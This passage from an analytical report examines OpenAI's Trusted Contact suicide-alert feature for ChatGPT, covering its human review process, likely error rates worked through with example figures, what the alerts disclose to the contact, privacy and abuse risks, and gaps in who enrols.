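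Part of that agreement would have occurred by chance. Two people who each pick "desirable" at random half the time will agree on 50% of cases. If each picks it 80% of the time, they will agree on 68% (0.8 × 0.8 for "desirable" plus 0.2 × 0.2 for "undesirable"). OpenAI did not report how often the clinicians gave each rating, so their agreement could have been well above chance or only a little above it.

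The clinicians were judging whether ChatGPT had responded well, not whether the user was at serious risk, so these figures are not an error rate for Trusted Contact. Judging risk could be easier when a user states a clear intention to die, for example, but harder in other cases, because Trusted Contact's reviewers may have less training than the clinicians and are trying to finish within an hour.

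The figures suggest that decisions in borderline cases will sometimes depend on which reviewer is on duty. A second reviewer would make these decisions more consistent but slower. OpenAI has not said whether reviewers can ask a colleague or a clinician for a second opinion.

### How OpenAI handles threats to other people

OpenAI has explained its review of possible violence against others in more detail. According to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published nine days before Trusted Contact launched, automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff then assess the flagged exchange alongside the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time. The staff work in secure systems with limited access to user information and have a duty of confidentiality.

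The reviewer can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on for closer examination. A ban may extend to the user's other accounts, and OpenAI tries to stop the person from opening new ones. The user can appeal.

Staff investigate more serious cases in greater depth, using structured criteria to assess the level of risk. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If OpenAI finds an imminent and credible risk to others, it notifies the police. The user does not need to have named a target, a method and a time, because the criteria are flexible enough to cover less explicit plans.

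In Trusted Contact, a second stage with expert advice would help with borderline cases, and structured criteria would make decisions more consistent. OpenAI may already use both for suicide risk, but it has not said so. An appeal would be less useful, since nobody can take back an alert once the contact has read it. The user would have to object before the decision, and OpenAI describes no way to do that.

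The extra steps also make more sense when the consequences are harsher. A ban takes away the user's account, and a police referral can lead to officers going to the user's home. A mistaken alert may embarrass the user and frighten the contact, but it goes to someone the user chose. OpenAI can reasonably accept weaker evidence for an alert than for a police referral, especially when a longer investigation could delay help.

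The two processes could overlap when a user talks about both suicide and hurting someone else. OpenAI has not explained whether one team would handle both risks, or whether the user would still get a notice before anyone read the conversation.

### Facebook's earlier programme

Facebook was combining software and human review to detect suicide risk long before ChatGPT existed. In November 2017 it announced that it was expanding a programme in which software looked for signs of suicidal thoughts in posts and live videos. The software ranked the posts by urgency, and trained staff decided how to respond. They could show the person a helpline number, suggest contacting a friend or, in the most urgent cases, call local emergency services.

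Facebook users did not have to enrol, so the programme could reach people who had never thought about naming a contact. But they had not agreed to it in advance, and the most serious outcome was a visit from strangers. Trusted Contact covers far fewer people but gives them more say in what happens. Facebook's staff could also look at comments from friends, who saw many of the posts and whose worried replies were a useful clue. OpenAI's reviewers lack this information because normally nobody else sees a user's conversation with ChatGPT.

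Ranking flagged conversations by urgency can make a large difference to waiting times. Suppose 12 conversations are waiting for a single reviewer, who needs ten minutes for each. If the reviewer takes them in order of arrival and the most urgent came in last, that user waits 110 minutes before anyone starts reading. If the software puts the most urgent first, the wait is close to zero, and the reviewer does no extra work. But a case that the software wrongly scores as less urgent can keep slipping down the queue as new ones arrive. OpenAI has not disclosed whether its reviewers read flagged conversations in order of urgency or arrival.

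## How often the system can be wrong

OpenAI has published no error rates for Trusted Contact. In its launch post, it concedes that "no system is perfect" but gives no figures, and its main help page gives none either. The closest thing to a statistic since the launch comes from a post about violence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, without breaking the number down. According to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), regular reports will begin in early 2027, but it is unclear whether they will cover Trusted Contact.

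A count of alerts would be of limited use anyway. To calculate precision, OpenAI would have to find out how many of the users whose chats led to alerts were at serious risk, which a chat may not reveal. To calculate recall, it would have to estimate how many people at risk its systems never flagged. Outsiders can do neither, but they can work out how the errors depend on a few quantities and look at how well similar systems have performed.

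### How rare the conversations are

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The share of messages is lower even though it includes implicit signs, probably because people in crisis also send many messages about other things.

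Neither estimate measures how many people are at serious risk. A novelist's messages might contain explicit indicators because of the plot, and some people in danger may never mention it to ChatGPT. OpenAI cautions that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the figures significantly. The estimates also cover all users, but Trusted Contact monitors only those who have enrolled. People who have been through a crisis have more reason to enrol, so the rate among enrolled users may well be higher.

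False alarms are hard to avoid when the thing being detected is rare. OpenAI compared the problem to testing for a rare disease when it explained why it tolerates some false positives. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Among a million people, a test that is 99.9% accurate for both the sick and the healthy would flag nearly all of the 100 sick people, but also about 1,000 healthy ones.

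### A worked example

The same arithmetic applies to Trusted Contact. If a million people have enrolled, OpenAI's 0.15% rate would mean that 1,500 of them are at serious risk in a given week. The other inputs are invented because OpenAI has not released the real ones.

Suppose the software has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, so it wrongly flags one in 200 of the people who are not at serious risk. It flags 1,350 of the 1,500 people at risk and misses 150. It also flags about 4,992 of the other 998,500 users. Its precision is therefore 1,350 out of 6,342, or 21%, and nearly four in five flags are false alarms, even though the software is right about 99.5% of the people who are not at risk.

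If reviewers approve an alert in 90% of the true cases and 10% of the false ones, OpenAI would send 1,215 correct alerts and 499 mistaken ones, raising precision to 71%. But reviewers would also reject alerts for 135 people who were at risk, increasing the number of missed cases from 150 to 285.

The reviewers would have to read about 38 conversations an hour, day and night. At ten minutes each, that is full-time work for about 26 people.

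### Changing the assumptions

The table shows how the result changes when one part of the example changes and the rest stays the same.

| Change to the example | Correct alerts | Mistaken alerts | Precision of alerts | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,215 | 499 | 71% | 285 of 1,500 |
| Only 100 people are at serious risk | 81 | 500 | 14% | 19 of 100 |
| 10,000 people are at serious risk | 8,100 | 495 | 94% | 1,900 of 10,000 |
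| The software's false-positive rate is 0.1% | 1,215 | 100 | 92% | 285 of 1,500 |
| Reviewers approve only 53% of true cases | 716 | 499 | 59% | 784 of 1,500 |
| Reviewers approve 98% of true cases and 30% of false ones | 1,323 | 1,498 | 47% | 177 of 1,500 |

The number of people at serious risk has the largest effect on precision. If 100 people are at risk instead of 1,500, six in seven alerts are mistaken, even with equally accurate software and reviewers. Both numbers are plausible. The number may be about 1,500 if "serious" covers anyone who has expressed a plan or an intention, but it could be far smaller if it covers only people likely to act within days. Without OpenAI's criteria, nobody outside the company can tell which number is closer to the truth.

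The version with 100 people also assumes that the software can distinguish those 100 from others who express suicidal thoughts as easily as from someone asking for a recipe. If it can't, precision will be lower still, but many of the false alarms would then concern people who are struggling and might be glad of a call.

The assumption that reviewers recognise 90% of true cases may be optimistic. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which clinicians predicting suicide plans caught only 53% of the true cases, and 70% of the cases they flagged were true. If reviewers did no better, OpenAI would miss more than half of the people at risk, even with software that caught 90% of them. Predicting a plan is harder than recognising one that the user has stated, so reviewers should do better in clear cases.

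### Why the two errors have different costs

A false alarm intrudes on the user's privacy and worries the contact. It can also make the feature less effective, because the user may then remove the contact or stop confiding in ChatGPT, and the contact may take the next alert less seriously.

These errors add up over time. If a weekly false-positive rate of 0.5% fell on users at random, about 23% of them would have at least one false flag within a year, and OpenAI would wrongly alert the contacts of about 2.6%. In practice the errors would not be random. Someone who writes dark fiction every evening might trigger flags repeatedly, while most users would never trigger one.

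A missed case can end in a death that somebody might have prevented. However, a person the system misses is usually no worse off than if Trusted Contact did not exist, unless someone was relying on it. For example, a contact who has heard nothing might assume all is well and put off a call they would otherwise have made. OpenAI tells users not to depend on the feature alone for their safety.

If a missed case is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, and *p* is the chance that the user is at serious risk, then the expected harm is *p* × *k* from staying silent and 1 − *p* from sending an alert. Sending the alert is better whenever *p* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1). If a missed case is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 1 in 21, or about 5%, so even a system whose alerts are right only 14% of the time could be worth having. But *k* should reflect how much an alert can achieve. If contacts rarely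 see the message in time or don't know how to help, *k* is lower, because the alert would have changed little.

OpenAI has some reason to prefer false alarms to missed emergencies, as it did with the parental alerts, because a mistaken alert does limited damage. The families suing the company also complain about deaths that nobody prevented, not needless warnings. But false alarms take up reviewers' time, which could delay help for someone in real danger, and users who find the feature intrusive can stop using it. OpenAI has not said how it weighs these risks in Trusted Contact.

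### What studies of similar software have found

Several research teams have measured how well software detects text about suicide. None of them tested Trusted Contact.

*Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (Bloom, Treves and colleagues, 2026) studied what 22 teenagers typed on their own phones. Trained raters labelled 171,468 messages, searches and other entries and found that 749 of them, or 0.44%, related to suicide. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, caught 86% of these, but only 36% of the entries it flagged were related to suicide. A word list that the researchers had developed for this age group caught the same share, and 57% of the entries it flagged were related to suicide. The researchers gave GPT-4o mini only a few examples instead of training it for the task, so a current model trained for the task should do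 better.

Text about suicide is also much more common than text that signals danger. In a larger group of teenagers, the researchers estimated that only 14.5% of suicide-related entries sincerely expressed the writer's own current and active suicidal thoughts or behaviour. About 20% were jokes or exaggerations. Only 53% of the entries matched by the word list were about suicide at all, so roughly one match in 13 should concern a reviewer. When the researchers used GPT-4o mini to pick out such entries, it found 65% of them, and 34% of the entries it picked were correct. Adults may joke less about suicide with a chatbot than teenagers do with their friends, and the researchers saw only what the teenagers typed, not the replies.

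The team also found that entries made between midnight and 6 a.m. were the most likely to relate to suicide. If ChatGPT conversations follow the same pattern, an average of 38 reviews an hour would understate the workload at night.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) used conversations more like those in ChatGPT. Its dataset was 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs several of the researchers. Clinicians read a random sample of 600 without knowing how an AI model had rated them, and found signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six. The model had flagged all six, along with five others, for a precision of 55%. With so few cases, the true recall could be from 54% to 100%.

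The researchers ran the model four times on each conversation so they could test different thresholds. In one batch of 10,000, a conversation went to clinicians if at least one run was positive and Ash's own safety classifier hadn't already caught it. Of the 276 conversations the clinicians read, 231 (84%) were false alarms, with no sign of risk. In a second batch, the researchers required three positive runs, and 33 of 68 conversations (49%) were false alarms.

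A random sample is the most direct way to find missed cases, because it includes conversations that no system has flagged. OpenAI could not easily review a random sample for Trusted Contact, because it promises users that it won't send their conversations to review without notifying them. But it could ask some enrolled users for permission.

Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested the model behind OpenAI's Moderation API in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*. On 1,800 simulated messages, half of them about a crisis, it caught 42% of the crisis messages and raised one false alarm. It missed so many partly because the crises included neglect and psychosis, which it was not designed to detect. It caught 68% of the messages about suicide. On another set of 794 messages about suicide and self-harm, it caught 88% but wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones. The harmless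 messages in the simulated set were about matters such as appointments and insurance, which are much easier to tell apart from a crisis. Most of the researchers work for Verily, a health technology company, and were comparing OpenAI's model with Verily's own filter.

Language can also affect accuracy. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) compared models trained on the same calls in Arabic and in English translation. The English model found 16 of 18 high-risk calls and raised 6 false alarms among 42 others. The Arabic model found 12 and raised 3 false alarms. The test was so small that the difference may be due to chance.

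The precision figures from these studies are hard to compare because true cases made up from 0.44% to half of the text. The last column of the table shows what precision would be if true cases made up 0.15%, assuming recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same.

| Test | Share of true cases | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision if true cases were 0.15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini on phone entries (Bloom and colleagues) | 0.44% | 86% | about 0.7% | 16% |
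| AI model on Ash conversations (Stamatis and colleagues) | 1% | 100% | 0.84% | 15% |
| OpenAI's moderation model on simulated messages (Nelson and colleagues) | 50% | 42% | 0.11% | 36% |
| The same model on messages about suicide and self-harm (Nelson and colleagues) | 50% | 88% | 10% | 1% |
| English model on helpline calls (*Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*) | 30% | 89% | 14% | 1% |

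The 21% in the worked example falls within this range. The two tests on text people produced in everyday use give about 15%, which suggests that the example, if anything, slightly overstates how well the software performs. OpenAI's systems may be considerably better than any of these, particularly if they combine several models.

The tests also counted different things. A low false-positive rate per message can still mean that many users are wrongly flagged. If software wrongly flags one message in 1,000, someone who sends 100 messages a week has a nearly 10% chance of at least one false flag that week.

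### False alarms in school monitoring

Thousands of American school districts use software that monitors what students write on school accounts and devices. Companies rarely disclose how often it is wrong, but some districts keep their own records.

*Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports on an Associated Press analysis of records from Lawrence, Kansas, where the school district used Gaggle, a product that scans students' accounts for signs of self-harm, violence and other problems. Over ten months, Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents. School officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework.

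These errors apparently remained after human review. Gaggle says that trained staff check flagged material for false positives before reporting it to a school, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, an online collection of reports about harm involving AI. A lawsuit by students alleges that the company outsources this work to contractors. A human check does not guarantee high precision. Officials in Lawrence considered slightly more than a third of the alerts to be about something real, compared with 71% in the main version of the worked example and 14% in the version with 100 people at risk.

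Gaggle is only loosely comparable to Trusted Contact. It also looks for nudity and threats, and a photography class set off some of the false alarms. School officials, not clinicians, decided which alerts were non-issues, and they may have dismissed some about students who were in trouble. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alarms. Officials credit the software with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and some people would accept several hundred false alarms for that.

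How much harm a mistake does depends heavily on who responds. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led the authorities to hospitalise students involuntarily in 72 cases. A lawyer told Lurye that many children remember the experience as traumatic. A mistaken alert from Trusted Contact should usually do far less harm.

Accurate alerts would not necessarily prevent suicides. Newsday reports that no independent study has shown that school monitoring measurably lowers student suicide rates. In 2023 the research organisation RAND found only "scant evidence" of benefits or risks. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the RAND report, said more alerts would not improve suicide prevention in schools without enough counsellors.

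### Missed cases in tests of the parental alerts

The school records don't cover missed cases. The best outside evidence is the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests of ChatGPT's parental alerts, in which more than a dozen new accounts triggered no alert. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* also reports figures for two accounts that testers used for weeks. Psychiatrists had decided in advance which prompts warranted a crisis resource. On one account, 541 of 990 prompts did, and the parent received two alerts, one three hours and the other three days after the first sign of a crisis. On the other, 251 of 450 did, and the parent received two alerts, both within an hour.

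Counted by person, the system caught both teenagers with a long history and none of the new ones. It would be wrong to count 539 misses out of 541 cases, because each account represented one teenager and a parent needs only one timely alert.

In the worked example, the software and the reviewers together catch 81% of people at risk. If the parental alerts worked that well and each new account's result were independent of the others, a dozen failures in a row would be practically impossible. Something probably affected many of the accounts at once, possibly the disputed linking delay.

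If the institute is right that the alerts depend on an account's history, recall is high for people who confide in ChatGPT over several weeks and low for those who bring up suicide for the first time. If Trusted Contact works the same way, it is most likely to miss someone in a sudden first crisis, and a single recall figure for all users would not show this difference.

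## What the trusted contact is told and what is withheld

If the reviewer decides to send an alert, the contact receives a few short paragraphs. A sample published by OpenAI first names the user and says they recently "discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern". It then explains that the recipient is getting the message because they are the user's trusted contact, and asks them to reach out.

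The rest of the sample covers how to respond. It links to tips for starting a supportive conversation, mentions small steps such as expressing care, and reassures contacts that they are not responsible for keeping the user safe. It ends with a warning that OpenAI's systems can misinterpret a conversation and that the user may feel differently by now. A contact who fears for the user's immediate safety should call emergency services or a helpline.

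The sample alert does not mention the human reviewer. A contact who hasn't read OpenAI's guide might take the warning about "our systems" to mean that software sent the alert on its own. Adding a sentence about the human review would correct this and give the contact a better reason to take the alert seriously.

### How the alert arrives

The alert can arrive by email, text message, WhatsApp or in ChatGPT, depending on which contact details the user entered and whether the contact has an account. If the user didn't enter the optional phone number and the contact doesn't use ChatGPT, the alert goes only by email, and the contact may not see it for hours. A text message is more likely to be noticed, but other people may be able to read it on the contact's locked screen. OpenAI does not say whether it checks that the contact has opened the alert, or whether it sends a second one.

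### What OpenAI leaves out

The alert contains no transcript, quotation or summary of the conversation. The sample alert gives no time for the conversation beyond "recently" and doesn't indicate how urgent the danger is or whether the user mentioned a plan. Judging by the sample, a contact would receive the same message about someone in immediate danger as about someone who has had vague suicidal thoughts for months.

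*Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026) ranks the kinds of access parents might want by how much they reveal, from no information to live access to the chat. Alerts about a particular event, such as a concerning prompt, are near the bottom, and Trusted Contact alerts belong there too. The next level up is a summary of the conversation, which OpenAI could in principle send but doesn't.

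### The case for withholding

OpenAI says it leaves out chat details to protect privacy. A conversation about suicide may also touch on the user's marriage, debts or drinking, or include harsh remarks about the contact. A friend can check on the user without knowing any of this. Universities UK's *Suicide-safer universities* (2022), a guide to involving students' families and friends in a crisis, notes that some students accept disclosure if staff omit certain facts, such as their sexual orientation or a drug problem.

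Withholding chats may also make people more willing to enrol and to speak openly. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health concerns who had used AI for emotional support. The most common reason they selected for turning to AI was not wanting to burden or worry another person (62%), and 53% feared being judged or misunderstood. People with these motives would have good reason to avoid a feature that sent their chats to a relative. But they would also have reason to avoid one that sent only a short alert, because a single sentence about suicide is enough to worry someone.

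The survey also suggests that people at higher risk of suicide have a weaker preference for being directed to outside help. Participants ranked possible chatbot responses to a statement of suicidal thoughts, and the researchers scored how strongly each person preferred crisis resources or a handover to a human over continued conversation. The average score was +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those with any, and +0.07 among those with two or more signs of risk. The question was hypothetical and did not concern Trusted Contact, but the result gives OpenAI a reason to keep the alert as unintrusive as it can.

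Participants rated openness about the limits of privacy 4.34 out of 5 for importance, above emotional warmth. A rule that contacts never see any chat content is easy to explain honestly. If reviewers could disclose whatever they thought necessary, users couldn't know in advance what their contacts might be told.

Finally, leaving chat details out of the alert lets the user decide what to tell the contact. If the contact calls, worried, the user can talk about losing their job, for example, and keep the rest private.

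OpenAI has published no evidence that withholding information from contacts increases enrolment, and the University of Bristol's experience suggests that people will sometimes agree to share more. Since 2017, Bristol has asked students to agree in advance that staff with serious concerns about them may share information with a chosen contact. According to Universities UK, more than 90% have consistently agreed. However, Bristol's staff usually tell the student before calling anyone and involve the student in deciding what to share. OpenAI's reviewers could not do the same without a way to talk to the user.

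### The case against withholding

An alert without details gives the contact no way to judge how urgent the situation is. An expert quoted in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), a study of when a chatbot should involve parents, said that clinicians distinguish vague negative feelings from specific plans. The reviewer may know which of these the user expressed, but the contact has to find out.

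The contact also can't correct a misreading, even though a close friend may understand the user's words far better than a stranger. A 2021 British consensus statement, supported by the Royal College of Psychiatrists and other professional bodies, described information from families as a key factor in determining risk. But OpenAI describes no way for a contact to tell it that the user always talks like this, or that the user has been giving away their belongings.

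Some parents bereaved by suicide have called on universities to share more information, believing that they could have intervened earlier. Their experience strongly supports alerting someone, but it gives weaker support for sending chat details, because even an alert without those details would have helped a great deal if a parent had heard nothing.

A contact who is told too little may also overreact. If they cannot tell a passing remark from a plan, they might call emergency services to be safe, and so bring about what the user feared. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 21% of participants had turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One worried that nobody would look after their husband, who has Alzheimer's disease, if they were admitted to hospital.

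Adding an urgency rating to alerts would be risky, because reviewers have only the text to go on, and a contact who saw "low urgency" might put off calling while the user's condition got worse. It would be safer to let users choose at enrolment whether an alert may mention a plan. The form OpenAI describes has only fields for the contact's details and a consent box, so it doesn't offer that choice. Users can partly make up for this by agreeing with their contact beforehand how to respond to an alert, for example with a phone call rather than a text.

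### One alert, two situations

In an invented example, Daniel has named his sister Ruth, who lives two hours away, as his trusted contact. On Tuesday evening he tells ChatGPT that he has lost his job and intends to end his life at the weekend. Ruth gets an alert at 11 p.m., but it doesn't tell her when he plans to do it.

If she calls at once and Daniel answers, the missing details matter little, because she can ask him. He can tell her about the job without mentioning his debts. If, without those details, she decides to wait until their lunch on Sunday, he could die before then. And if she calls but he doesn't answer, she has to decide whether to send an ambulance based on one sentence.

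Now suppose the alert is a false alarm. Daniel is drafting a talk for a charity walk and describes, in the present tense, a crisis he went through at 19. The reviewer thinks the crisis is happening now. Ruth receives the same message. She has heard Daniel rehearse the talk, so a few words about the subject of the conversation would probably have let her spot the mistake. Instead she has a frightening night, and if Daniel's phone is off, paramedics may wake him. A full transcript would have spared them this, but it might also have shown her his questions about a medical test he hadn't mentioned to anyone.

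Whether the alert is right or wrong, the contact can learn most of what OpenAI withholds by phoning the user, so the details matter most when the contact can't get through. As a compromise, OpenAI could keep the alert bare but let a reviewer tell a contact who can't reach the user whether the user mentioned a plan. Staff would then have to answer contacts at any hour, and a contact with bad motives could falsely claim to have had no answer. A simpler option is for OpenAI to ask contacts to get in touch with the user the same day. The sample alert sets no time, and this request would make Ruth less likely to wait until Sunday, while revealing nothing about the chat.

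### What OpenAI asks of contacts

OpenAI's guide for contacts recommends checking in calmly and directly. It suggests finding a private moment, asking open questions and listening before trying to solve anything. It warns against playing down the person's feelings, judging them or making them feel guilty. OpenAI says the guide draws on outside expert advice.

If the contact is worried about suicide, OpenAI advises asking directly, for example, "Are you having thoughts about ending your life?" OpenAI cites research showing that asking does not increase suicidal thoughts or behaviour, though many people fear it could plant the idea. If the answer is yes, the contact should keep talking with the person and ask whether they are thinking of hurting themselves today or soon, and what would help them feel safe.

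By asking these questions, the contact can learn how urgent the situation is, which the alert doesn't say. The contact should call emergency services if the person may be in immediate danger, has a plan or cannot stay safe. Otherwise, the contact can offer to call a crisis line together or help find a professional, and arrange a time to talk again. If the person doesn't want to talk but seems able to stay safe, OpenAI advises respecting that and letting them know they can talk later.

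The guide is less helpful on whether to mention the alert. It says the contact can keep the conversation general at first, and it suggests opening by saying that the person hasn't seemed like themselves lately, among other options. After the notice, the user will probably guess why the contact is calling, so pretending to have noticed something could seem evasive when trust matters. It would be more honest to say that a message from ChatGPT prompted the call.

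Telling contacts that they are not responsible for the user's safety is fair, since they are untrained and doing a favour, and it may make them more willing to accept the role. But each account has only one contact, so OpenAI has nobody else to alert if that person does not respond. A contact who reads the message may therefore be the only person in the user's life who knows about the concern, and is unlikely to feel free of responsibility.

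### What parents of teenagers may learn

Parents receive alerts about more kinds of danger than trusted contacts do, but they don't see the conversation either. The table compares the two features, based on OpenAI's current help pages.

| | Contact of an adult user | Parent of a linked teenager |
|---|---|---|
| Possible reasons | A serious safety concern about suicide | Serious self-harm concerns, possible disordered eating, or an account closed over conversations about violence |
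| Content | The general reason, a request to check in and a link to guidance | The type of concern, any account closure and, where available, support resources |
| Chat content | None | None |
| Channels | Email, text message, WhatsApp or in-app | Email, text message or push notification |
| Review before sending | Always | Always for self-harm and eating concerns; the process may differ for account closures |

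OpenAI announced the alerts about violence on 13 July 2026 and said they should not apply to fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger. OpenAI says a parent who asks its support team for more information will not get the transcript.

*Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* reports that parents often wanted a fuller view of their children's chats, while experts worried that constant oversight would stop young people from confiding. The experts considered explicit self-harm or suicidal thoughts serious enough to involve parents, but not ordinary sadness or loneliness.

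When OpenAI introduced the parental alerts, it promised to share only what parents or emergency responders needed to protect the teenager. It was also working out when to involve emergency services, for example if there was an imminent threat to life and it could not reach a parent. OpenAI has described no such fallback for Trusted Contact. An adult's contact may need that fallback, and information about urgency, more than a parent does, because a parent can often check on the teenager in the next room.

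### When the contact is the wrong person

Even the shortest alert discloses sensitive health information, because it links the user's name to suicide. The contact has no professional duty to keep this confidential. OpenAI's guide suggests that a contact who can't reach the user consider asking another trusted person to check on them. This is sensible in an emergency, but it may spread the news to someone the user would not have chosen.

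The risk grows if the relationship changes. A woman who named her husband and later left him may forget that he is still her contact. An alert would tell him about her mental health during the separation, and he could bring it up in a dispute over their children. A controlling partner could use an alert to justify taking charge of the user's phone or money. The partner could also have pressured the user into naming them, and a ticked consent box would not reveal that.

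Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* that the person who receives Trusted Contact alerts could be the one causing the harm. Their study concerned children, and they interviewed its 19 participants, all of whom worked with young people, before the feature existed. Still, one disagreement among the participants illustrates the problem. When a chatbot advised a child to talk to their mother, one practitioner endorsed the advice and another thought it could be very dangerous. Varadarajan and colleagues also caution that a chatbot should not assume a relationship is safe.

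OpenAI leaves that judgement to the user, who is in the best position to make it, at least at the time of enrolment. If the relationship later deteriorates, the user can replace the contact, but the contact is notified of the removal, which could provoke a controlling partner. OpenAI's guide for contacts lists several possible reasons for removal, including being too young for the role. This does little to hide the user's decision, since an adult partner would know that age wasn't the reason. The user also can't quietly add a friend as a second contact.

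Removing contacts without telling them would be safer for users in abusive relationships, but in ordinary relationships, a former contact who still expected an alert might take the silence as a sign that the user was well.

A trusted contact can withdraw through OpenAI's support team, which can take up to a week. This helps a friend who has drifted away or can no longer cope with the role, but it doesn't protect the user from a controlling contact, who would have strong reasons to stay.

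Many outdated choices of contact will go unnoticed. Universities UK recommends that universities ask students to update their contacts every year because, for instance, a student who develops a drug problem may no longer want a parent to be called. OpenAI doesn't mention a regular reminder in its help pages, although users can ask ChatGPT to check the status of their trusted contact.

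## Whom the alerts reach and whether they are likely to help

OpenAI can send an alert only about someone who enrolled beforehand. It has not disclosed how many people have enrolled, though its spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that the company had seen "good adoption" of Trusted Contact.

Low enrolment can limit what the alerts achieve more than missed detections do. In an invented example, 2% of ChatGPT users at serious risk have enrolled, the software and reviewers catch 81% of those, and 70% of the contacts get through to the user in time. A contact then reaches about 1.1% of all users at serious risk in time. Perfect detection would raise this to 1.4%, while doubling enrolment would raise it to 2.3%.

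### Gaps in coverage

Trusted Contact works only on personal accounts, so a student who confides in ChatGPT through a university's Edu workspace is not covered there, presumably even if they have turned the feature on in a personal account.

The alerts may also miss spoken conversations. Raila said the feature isn't available in ChatGPT's voice mode, though OpenAI is working on it. This could mean only that users can't set it up by voice, or that spoken conversations never lead to an alert. If they never do, an enrolled user who talked about suicide aloud would wrongly expect their trusted contact to be alerted. OpenAI's main help page did not mention voice in August 2026, so enrolled users may not know about the limit.

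The feature also offers little to people who have nobody suitable to name. OpenAI recommends choosing someone the user can usually reach and feels comfortable being honest with. Badly isolated people may have no such person, and the feature has no alternative, such as a counsellor or crisis line volunteer.

### NPR's test

In September 2026, the NPR reporter Rhitu Chatterjee tried to find out how ChatGPT tells people about Trusted Contact. Chatterjee already used ChatGPT but had never seen a message about the feature, and neither had an editor or several other users.

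Megan Lim, a producer who had never used ChatGPT, then created an account on her phone. The app asked her to choose a voice but did not mention Trusted Contact. When she asked about it, ChatGPT replied that it saw no feature for that purpose and suggested she might be thinking of another app. It acknowledged the feature only after Chatterjee contradicted it, and then explained that users have to set it up themselves in the settings.

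Lim seems to have been talking to ChatGPT in voice mode, where the feature is unavailable. That may partly explain the wrong answer, but not why she saw no mention of the feature while signing up. The wrong answer matters because OpenAI tells users on its help page that they can ask ChatGPT how to manage a trusted contact. Someone who had heard of the feature and asked about it might give up if told the wrong thing. But this was an informal test with one new account, so it can't show how often ChatGPT makes the mistake.

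According to Raila, ChatGPT "may" tell people to set up Trusted Contact when their messages suggest suicidal thoughts and significant distress. This is late for the current crisis, because the feature doesn't start working until the contact accepts, which can take up to a week, but it could help in the next one.

There is little sign that any of this has changed since September. *Safety*, OpenAI's list of safety announcements, has nothing about Trusted Contact between 7 October and 9 November 2026, but OpenAI could have added a prompt for new users or extended the feature to voice without announcing it there.

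### What the specialists told NPR

Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before an emergency. NPR compared this to naming an emergency contact at a doctor's office. A prompt during sign-up would cost OpenAI very little. Most people would probably skip it, but they would at least know the feature existed.

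Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who heads the suicide prevention non-profit Now Matters Now, tried the feature and found the steps simple, though she thought they might be harder for someone who was very upset. Her organisation runs peer support groups for people who have suicidal thoughts or have survived an attempt. Earlier in 2026, she and her colleagues held focus groups with them about chatbots. Participants said it would help to choose a trusted contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly.

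Whiteside says the participants wanted somebody "they could reach out to" when the thoughts became overwhelming. This supports the notice, which encourages the user to call the contact, more than it supports the alert, in which OpenAI contacts that person and the user may not want it to. The participants had also already sought support from other people, so they may be more open to the idea than most.

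Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, doubted that the feature would appeal to people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. People who are seriously considering suicide often believe that they are a burden and that others would be better off without them, she said, and she wasn't sure a chatbot could help them overcome that belief. She also said it can't replace the work a trained mental health provider does with a patient to identify the right contacts. Still, she saw the feature as another opportunity for human support.

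If Lockman is right, the people who enrol will tend to be those who already find it easiest to ask for help. Not wanting to burden others was also the most common reason for turning to AI in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues.

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes someone whom an opt-in feature might not have reached. Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, died by suicide in February 2025, more than a year before Trusted Contact existed. She had shared her suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT for months, but her parents, her best friend and her therapist did not know how serious those thoughts were. She had several people she could have named as her contact, but nobody can know whether she would have done so while keeping so much from them, or whether she might have done so earlier, when she was well.

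Wilcox raised a different concern in the same article, about AI tools in general. She said a person who intends to die needs to be connected to someone trained to assess suicide risk who can get them into care. A trusted contact usually has no such training, so they may help most by getting the user professional help, which OpenAI's guide for contacts suggests doing.

### Evidence from safety planning

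No study has tested whether an alert from a chatbot company prevents suicide attempts. The closest evidence comes from programmes in which clinicians help patients plan for a crisis or involve people they know.

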